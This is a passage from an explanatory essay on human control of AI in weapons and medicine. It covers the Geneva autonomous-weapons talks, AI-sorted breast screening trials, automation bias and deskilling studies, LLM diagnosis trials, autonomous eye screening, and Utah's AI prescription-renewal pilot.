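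Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what the system can do and that others can fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado failed the tracking condition. The crew had a good reason to fire at Iraqi missiles, but the software responded to a flight path that a missile and a descending jet could share. The battery was also weak on the tracing condition, since the Army had not taught crews enough about how the software could go wrong. A person approved the Minab strike, but it still failed the tracking condition because the target list did not reflect that the building was a school. The homing missile might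 meet both conditions if the officer understands it and only the chosen tanks are within its reach, even though nobody can stop it.

On this account, meaningful human control is closer to the American position than either side's slogans suggest. Both allow the person's role to vary with the weapon. The two conditions give critics a more definite standard than "appropriate" does, but a treaty based on them would need to settle whose reasons count and how an inspector could tell whether a weapon responds to those reasons.

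### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one, though openness to talks is a much weaker commitment than support. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war did not anticipate machines that select targets. Russia maintains that those laws already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States wanted voluntary norms before any prohibition.

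The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates met informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes EU diplomats as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

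At 4.30 on the last morning, negotiators announced a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome.

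The Swiss view is easier to defend if the experts produce specific rules, because countries could adopt them in their own policies even without a treaty. But the countries that wanted a treaty had already softened their position in the final hours because they feared getting nothing, and they will face the same veto in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate it elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. Most of the world's countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five European members that border Russia decided to leave. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major powers could also lose members, since a country is unlikely to give up a weapon for long if it expects to face that weapon in a war.

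## Breast screening: the machine sorts, radiologists decide

In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists look at every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Nearly all scans show no cancer, and radiologists are scarce. A trial in southern Sweden used software to decide whether each scan needed one reader or two. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the new arrangement or the old one, then counted the cancers each missed. No comparable trial of Patriot or Maven is public.

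### Two readers for every scan

Two readers each decide whether a scan looks normal or the woman should be recalled for further tests. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually settles the case, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, a study of the Norwegian programme.

The second reader finds few extra cancers for the time spent. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an earlier estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as they assume, finding each extra cancer takes about 45 hours. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, a shortfall expected to reach 40% by 2028, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader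 in breast screening*.

Even with two readers, screening misses some cancers. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a scan that readers had passed as normal. When researchers went back to those scans, they found highly suspicious signs in 20 to 30% of the interval cancers.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

In the trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a program named Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the scan. This is how it worked out among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

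| Score | Scans | Readers | Marks on the image | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 |

The software failed to score another 306 scans, which went through the ordinary procedure. It marked suspicious areas on scans and gave each area its own score. Radiologists saw the overall score from the start but read the scan before switching on the marks.

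Radiologists made every decision about recall, and could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting. The software could neither recall a woman nor clear her. At least one radiologist looked at every woman's images, and the software decided only how many would.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the score before they looked at the mammograms, even though this seems to invite automation bias. They hoped that a low score would make readers less likely to recall a woman over a doubtful spot, and that a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a real cancer.

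The software flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the flag was obviously false. Radiologists still dismissed about three-fifths of the flags. They recalled 189 of the 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. False alarms were no more common with AI, since 98.5% of women without cancer were not recalled in either group. The AI group needed 44% less reading in the interim results, and that figure hardly changed in the full trial.

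Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial can't show that AI prevented any. ecancer reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate" of later diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

The trial showed that the AI arrangement was *non-inferior*, meaning that it is unlikely to be worse by more than a margin set beforehand. The researchers set that margin at a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. The result doesn't mean that the two arrangements are equal, and a smaller margin could have changed the verdict.

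The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because the percentage is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

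Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the remaining 65 or so cancers were presumably still undiscovered in the standard group when the count ended. Some will turn up at a later screening, and finding them sooner may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case some women in the AI group had treatment they didn't need.

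The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the additional ones were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the control group. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, with 100 in the AI group against 67 in the control group. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

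It also tested the sorting and the marks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. All the reading took place at one clinic, with one program and mostly experienced radiologists. The gain may be smaller in countries where only one radiologist normally reads each scan. AuntMinnie reports that a Johns Hopkins study in that setting found no significant change in detection or recall with AI. However, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a Korean study that found 13.8% more cancers with AI.

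Results from national programmes in Europe look more like the Swedish ones. Denmark's detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women, in which the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither country assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists may account for part of the gain.

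### Ten thousand women

The figures below are the trial's counts scaled to 10,000 women in each arrangement, except for the hours, which are estimated at 50 readings an hour.

| Per 10,000 women | Two readers, no AI | Software sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with one reader | 0 | 9,214 |
| Scans with two readers | 10,000 | 786 |
| Consensus meetings | 370 | 381 |
| All readings, including those at meetings | 20,747 | 11,547 |
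| Hours of reading | 415 | 231 |
| Women recalled | 194 | 209 |
| Cancers found at screening | 50 | 64 |
| False alarms | 145 | 146 |
| Interval cancers | 18 | 16 |

In the ordinary arrangement, the radiologists spend 415 hours and recall 194 women. Further tests find cancer in 50 of them, and the rest are cleared after an anxious wait. Of the women who got a normal result, 18 are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening is due.

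With the software, two radiologists read the scans of the 716 women who score 10 and the 69 who get no score. One radiologist reads each of the others. The radiologists save 184 hours, find 14 more cancers and cause about one more false alarm. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would send more cases to a meeting for reassurance, but this hardly happened.

### Why screening suits this division

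Routing helps only if a rule can pick out the hard cases beforehand, and Transpara's score came close to doing that. Scans that scored 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists found one cancer for roughly every half-hour they spent reading those scans, compared with one for every 100 hours spent on scans scoring 1 to 7.

This is possible because the disease is rare and the number of scans is very large. A small clinic that saw 50 worrying patients a week would have far less routine work to take away.

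Radiologists in screening also get feedback on their decisions. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and the cancer registry shows who was diagnosed later, though feedback on a missed cancer can take two years. Most of the experiments in which people and AI did badly together gave participants no such feedback. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback helped the Swedish radiologists learn when to trust the software, since the gain in cancers found grew from 20% in the interim results to 29% in the full trial. Chance could also explain the growth.

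Finally, a mistaken recall is easier to correct than a missed cancer. Around 70% of the women recalled in each group turned out not to have cancer. Recall leads to more tests rather than straight to surgery, so the harm from a false alarm is mostly worry and clinic time. A woman whose cancer is missed waits one and a half to two years for her next screening, and by then the cancer may have reached a later stage.

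### When the software is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how bad advice affects radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

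| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. If these percentages apply to the last 40 scans, where 70% of the suggestions were right, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right overall, less than if they had copied every suggestion. The very experienced readers got about 71%, roughly the same as if they had copied.

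The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a real clinic. The AI was fictional, and its 30% error rate was, as Sánchez notes, far higher than that of systems in use. No patient depended on the answers. The two columns also come from different scans, and some of the scans with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. A suggested category is also harder to check than a mark that shows a reader where to look.

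A later experiment with brain scans found a smaller effect on experts. Nine readers looked for aneurysms with and without AI, and some of the AI's marks were false. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times, according to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The experiment had so few readers that this result might not hold for experts generally.

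In screening, a missing mark is probably more worrying than a false one, because a recall can correct a false one. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms while researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included a large number of AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the readers were in a similar position to a Swedish radiologist who reads a scan alone and sees a score of 3 and no AI marks.

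Dratsch has suggested showing radiologists how confident the software is in each result and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society. The Swedish trial didn't isolate either measure, but it counted all interval cancers together, including those a radiologist missed because a low score had reassured her. The AI group had about 82, no more than the standard group. That is better evidence about screening than an experiment with planted errors, but it applies only to software as accurate as the trial's.

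### Doctors who get used to it

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight growths on the screen as they work. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

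In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started using such software. According to Sánchez, they looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before, or 28.4%, and in 145 of 648 afterwards, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

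The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without the software after a centre adopted it may differ from those examined before. The season or workload could also have affected the result. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. The doctors might have concentrated less because they expected help, which would be easier to reverse than a real loss of ability.

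Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. He chose studies by himself and didn't aim for a complete list, so he may have missed one.

MASAI can't show whether radiologists lose skill when they use AI routinely. Its 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they kept practising without AI about half the time. If they had lost skill anyway, they would have done worse on the standard group's scans, making AI look better by comparison. There is little sign of a large loss, because detection in the standard group stayed at about 5 per 1,000, the clinic's usual rate. A programme that used AI for every scan would give radiologists none of that practice. It could instead choose some sessions at random to be read without AI. This would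 take some extra reading, but it would also let the programme keep measuring how well its radiologists do unaided.

### Letting the software clear women alone

In the interim results, one radiologist spent the equivalent of 609 hours reading 30,464 low-scoring scans and found six cancers. Had nobody read those scans, screening would have found 238 cancers in the AI group. That is six fewer than the 244 actually found, but still 35 more than the 203 found in the standard group.

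MASAI didn't test this. Gommers has said its results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist still read every scan, according to AJMC. A Spanish trial published in March 2026 came much closer to doing so. Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba applied two strategies to the scans of 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the same version of Transpara labelled scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal without any human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

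The software cleared 19,917 scans, which reduced reading by 63.6%. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. But it also recalled more women, 5.5% compared with 4.8%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes that increase as non-inferior, while OncoDaily says it failed the non-inferiority test. OncoDaily's version makes more sense, because the limit was a relative increase of 5% and recalls rose by almost 15%.

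Double reading found eleven cancers in scans the software had cleared. Nine were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Based on the published percentages, the software missed about one cancer in every 1,000 tomosynthesis scans it cleared and one in every 5,400 ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to the one in 5,000 from Sweden. A programme might reasonably let software clear ordinary mammograms but not tomosynthesis scans.

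Radiologists in Córdoba also read every woman's scan in the usual way, so no woman depended on the software alone. This made the trial safe, but it meant that nobody could count the interval cancers that would have occurred under the AI strategy.

A woman with a low score can still have cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of 1,254 cancers, under 3% of the cancers found by screening scored 1 to 7, compared with 36% of the interval cancers. Two radiologists had also passed those scans, so a human reader would not have helped most of these women. Their cancers may have been invisible on the scan or not yet there.

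Radiologists also do work that a risk score doesn't cover. In MASAI they could ask for a new image if the first was poor, and they recalled some women who had reported a lump. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls. A clinic that let software clear scans would need another way to send women with symptoms to a doctor.

Mistakes by software can also be harder to notice. A tired radiologist misses a few cancers on a bad day, but a faulty update or a badly adjusted X-ray machine could affect every score in a region. If nobody reads the low-scoring scans, the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Radiologists could catch a gross failure by reading a random 1,000 of the cleared scans, because about six of those women would have cancer if the scores had become meaningless. This check would not reliably detect a smaller decline,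 since a sample that size normally contains no cancers.

Old scans with known outcomes are a better way to test new versions of the software, and Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for this purpose. A newer version of one model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*.

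In the United States, a radiologist still makes every final reading, for legal and ethical reasons and because of patients' preferences, according to DenseBreast-info, an educational site on breast screening. The Córdoba researchers have called for more work on the law and on safety before programmes leave low-risk scans unread by radiologists. A health service that did so would have to decide who is responsible if a cancer is missed in a scan that no person saw, and whether to tell women that only a machine had read their scans.

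## Diagnosis: doctors with AI advice and AI working alone

Diagnosing a patient with a fever and a rash is more open-ended than screening, in which a radiologist answers one question about one kind of image. The doctor has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, and the answer could be any of several hundred diseases. Chatbots turned out to be good at this kind of diagnosis, at least on written cases, but the doctors who used one in an early randomised trial hardly improved.

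### The 2024 puzzle

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so they could not have been in the AI's training data. All the doctors could use Google and the usual medical references, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4.

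For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored each part. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times.

| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with the usual references | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
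| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores by two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone could score 92%, but the doctors who used it gained little of its advantage over them.

The 92% needs some caution because it comes from only six cases, and the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 while the doctors got no training. The scoring also rewarded complete written answers, which are easy for a chatbot but tedious for a doctor in a hurry, though the doctors could have asked GPT-4 for complete answers too. Sánchez points out that the usual explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors rejecting good suggestions that clashed with their first impression, are still untested.

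### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

AI models have improved a great deal since then. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which makes a language model work like a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and the doctors 47%.

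In these cases, the AI or the doctor starts with a short description, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate program holds the full record and releases a finding only on request. This is closer to real practice than Goh's cases, which gave the relevant facts at the start.

The comparison with doctors is also fairer than it used to be. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised an earlier version in which 21 doctors scored 20% without textbooks or colleagues. Giving the doctors reference materials addresses part of that criticism, but they were still generalists, and a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist.

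The hard cases come from the New England Journal of Medicine, which tends to publish cases of unusual diseases. A system that readily suggests rare diagnoses will do well on them, and its score doesn't measure how many healthy people it would send for scans. The emergency cases are better in this respect, but in both sets someone had already described the patient in writing. Real patients forget which pills they take, or play down their drinking. They may also get worse while the doctor waits for a test result, which a simulation supplies at once. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not measure patient outcomes and that a hospital study is to follow.

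An earlier *Science* paper, from April 2026, used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Using the limited information available on arrival, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right or nearly the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one case in which the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained his heart inflammation. The model read the records afterwards, so nobody acted on its answers. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that doctors are generally better at the analysing stage.

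### Why advice is wasted

The most useful explanation of how doctors waste good advice comes from radiology. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various conditions. The radiologists saw the image either alone or with the AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both.

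The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' readings. The AI's estimates did not improve their readings on average. Confident estimates helped, but uncertain ones made the readings worse. Radiologists also took longer when they had the estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. This is the opposite of automation bias, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later economics paper on AI advice, calls it "automation neglect". The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

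A made-up case shows how the two mistakes interact. Say one patient in ten with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's result, taken alone, would multiply the odds by nine. How far she should move depends on how much of the AI's evidence is new to her. If it reacted to something she had missed, she should multiply her odds by the full nine. If it reacted to the same shadow, she has already counted that evidence and should not move at all. Suppose that she half trusts the AI, never thinks about overlap, and always multiplies by three:

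| Is the AI's evidence new to her? | Correct multiplier | Correct probability | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 9 | 80% | 57% |
| Part of it | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| None of it | 1 | 31% | 57% |

She is too cautious about the patient in the top row and too confident about the one in the bottom row. Telling her to trust the AI more would help with the first patient but make her even more wrong about the last. To get both right, she would need to know what the AI based its estimate on, which she can't learn from a percentage alone.

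Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless somebody can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. The AI would keep the cases it is confident about, and a radiologist would read the rest without seeing its estimate. This is routing with less human involvement than in the Swedish screening trial, where somebody still looked at every scan.

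Those radiologists were new to the software, and practice may change how they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 real scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking, and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Patient deaths did not change while each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled. That is reassuring, although deaths are an imprecise measure of how well radiologists read scans.

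Some radiologists in the study still rejected half of the clots the software flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. Unless their patients were very different, at least one of these groups was using the software badly.

### Who gives an opinion first

If doctors are bad at combining their own opinion with the AI's, software could do some of it for them. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial prompted by Goh's result, 70 clinicians worked with a version of GPT-4 built for the purpose. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment first, while others had to commit to their own before seeing it.

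| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with the usual references | 75% |
| Doctor commits first, then sees the AI's view | 82% |
| AI gives its view first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Doctors in both arrangements clearly did better than doctors using the usual references, so a better process gave them much of the benefit from AI advice that the doctors in Goh's study had missed. The difference between the two arrangements was not statistically significant, and neither beat the AI working alone.

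Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice protects a doctor's judgement from wrong suggestions. This makes less difference when the AI is right about 90% of the time, because there are few wrong suggestions and a doctor who simply follows the AI does well. A trial with an accurate AI therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

Two trials in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, also from 2025, come closer to testing this. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. In one trial, GPT-4o raised their scores from about 43% to 71%, a far larger gain than Goh found, though the model alone still did better. In the other, the researchers put deliberate errors into the AI's advice on three of six cases, and average scores fell from about 85% to 73%. Training seems to have helped doctors use good advice but not to have protected them from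 bad advice. However, the trials didn't include untrained doctors, so the training may not have caused the gain.

The kind of decision may matter as well. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on what to do for a patient, such as whether to start a treatment or order another test. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. These questions often have several reasonable answers, so a doctor can take a useful point from the AI without deciding whose answer is right.

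In a third arrangement, the AI alerts the clinician only when it detects a problem. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reported on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Software checked clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red required the clinician to look at the AI's comments before going on. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the software. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, and OpenAI was testing its own model. But the study involved actual patients, and clinicians had to form a view before the AI could criticise it.

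This suits a busy clinic because the clinician spends extra time only on visits where the AI disagrees. It has the same weakness as Maven's flags on doubtful targets, since she may take a green signal to mean that nothing is wrong. A hospital could find out how often this happens by having another doctor review some of the green cases without seeing the signal.

### A machine that screens eyes

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI test that could give a screening result without a doctor reading the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs after a few hours' training. If the software finds more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise she comes back in a year.

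The task is narrow. The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or older who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it required a particular camera. The software does not screen for glaucoma or any other eye disease. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result.

The maker tested the software on 900 people at ten primary-care sites before the FDA decided. Of the 819 with usable results, 198 had the disease according to specialists who graded much more detailed images. The software caught 173 of these cases and missed 25, or about one in eight. It also sent 65 of the 621 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. Many Americans with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so for them the alternative to the software is no examination at all. A test at the clinic they already visit could find disease that would otherwise go undetected.

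The software does the reading alone, but a specialist examines anyone it refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. The 25 people it missed got no such check. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's errors when a clinic uses it as directed. It can do this partly because the task is limited enough for an insurer to estimate how often the software will miss the disease. That would be much harder for a chatbot that gives advice on any symptom.

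### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah began a broader experiment in January 2026, when it let software from Doctronic renew prescriptions. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not step in, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The pilot covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software can renew a doctor's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change the treatment. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) lists painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs among the exclusions. The patient pays $4, confirms her identity and answers questions about her health. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then sends the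 renewal to a pharmacy or transfers her to a doctor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Human checks on Doctronic's prescription renewals are due to loosen in three phases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says that the company's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is issued, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The software then works alone unless its own rules require a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases and the third as random sampling. The pilot was still in its first phase in the summer, with a doctor involved in every renewal.

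Even a perfect record in the first phase would leave considerable doubt. If an event never happens in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 250 faultless renewals, dangerous errors could affect as many as one patient in 83. After 1,250, the limit is about one in 400, or 250 dangerous renewals in every 100,000.

Utah published results from the first five months in May. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

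- The AI recommended renewal for 720. The first doctor agreed with about 655 of these and wanted more information, such as a blood test, for the other 65.
- The AI passed 280 to a doctor. The doctors thought it was right to do so in about 193 cases and too cautious in 87.

Doctronic's summary also gives a higher agreement rate of 97%, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

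One of the company's founders has said that the company can tune the system to approve more of the cases in which it was too cautious. That would help patients if the software could approve those 87 cases without also approving any of the 193. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's AI office says it is in no hurry for this change.

By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600, according to data that the radio station KUER published and Nonalgorithmic summarises. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI about safety. The company reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its data for the state.

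The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The board wrote that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and catch side effects. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to a similar worry, pointing out that ordinary renewals often get little individual review either. Both can be right, because the board was describing what a refill should involve, while a busy clinic may approve a list of refills at the end of the day.

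Reviewing doctors also judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected. Some of the drugs, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require regular blood tests, and no public information shows that the software has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The bank's fraud software in the first section similarly lacked information about the customer's holiday.

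To settle the matter, Utah would need to compare these patients with similar ones who renewed through a clinic, and count bad reactions, overdue blood tests and weeks without medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in the spring, on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In October, Utah nevertheless allowed an AI system to write first prescriptions for acne, though a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

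### Reasons to keep a doctor in charge

Even if an AI is better than doctors at diagnosis, there are several reasons to want a doctor, but not all of them require her to diagnose the patient.

Somebody has to examine the patient, because a chatbot can't press on an abdomen or notice that a man who says he is fine can hardly get out of his chair. A doctor or nurse could handle this gathering stage and leave the analysis to the AI. But the stages are hard to separate completely, because what a doctor looks for depends on what she suspects. If she stops forming her own suspicions, she may examine less well and give the AI worse information.

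Patients also want different things. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a clot in her lung, *B* the benefit of treatment if she does, and *H* the harm of treatment if she doesn't. Treatment makes sense when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

For a healthy 40-year-old, the harm from blood thinners might be a ninth of the benefit, so she should take them if *p* is above 10%. For a frail woman who often falls and dreads a bleed, the harm might be half the benefit, which raises the threshold to 33%. If the AI puts the probability at 20% for both, the first should have treatment and the second probably shouldn't. The patient's values affect *B* and *H* but not *p*. Somebody has to discuss those values with her, and a doctor can do so using the AI's estimate of *p*, as long as the software reports that probability instead of only recommending treatment.

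To give consent, a patient needs to understand what the treatment involves, what else she could choose and that she can refuse. Doctors already ask for consent to treatments that rest on somebody else's reading of a scan or biopsy. But a doctor who doesn't know why the AI suspects a clot will struggle to answer when the patient naturally asks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI before it handles a request. Telling them this isn't the same as discussing whether the drug still suits them.

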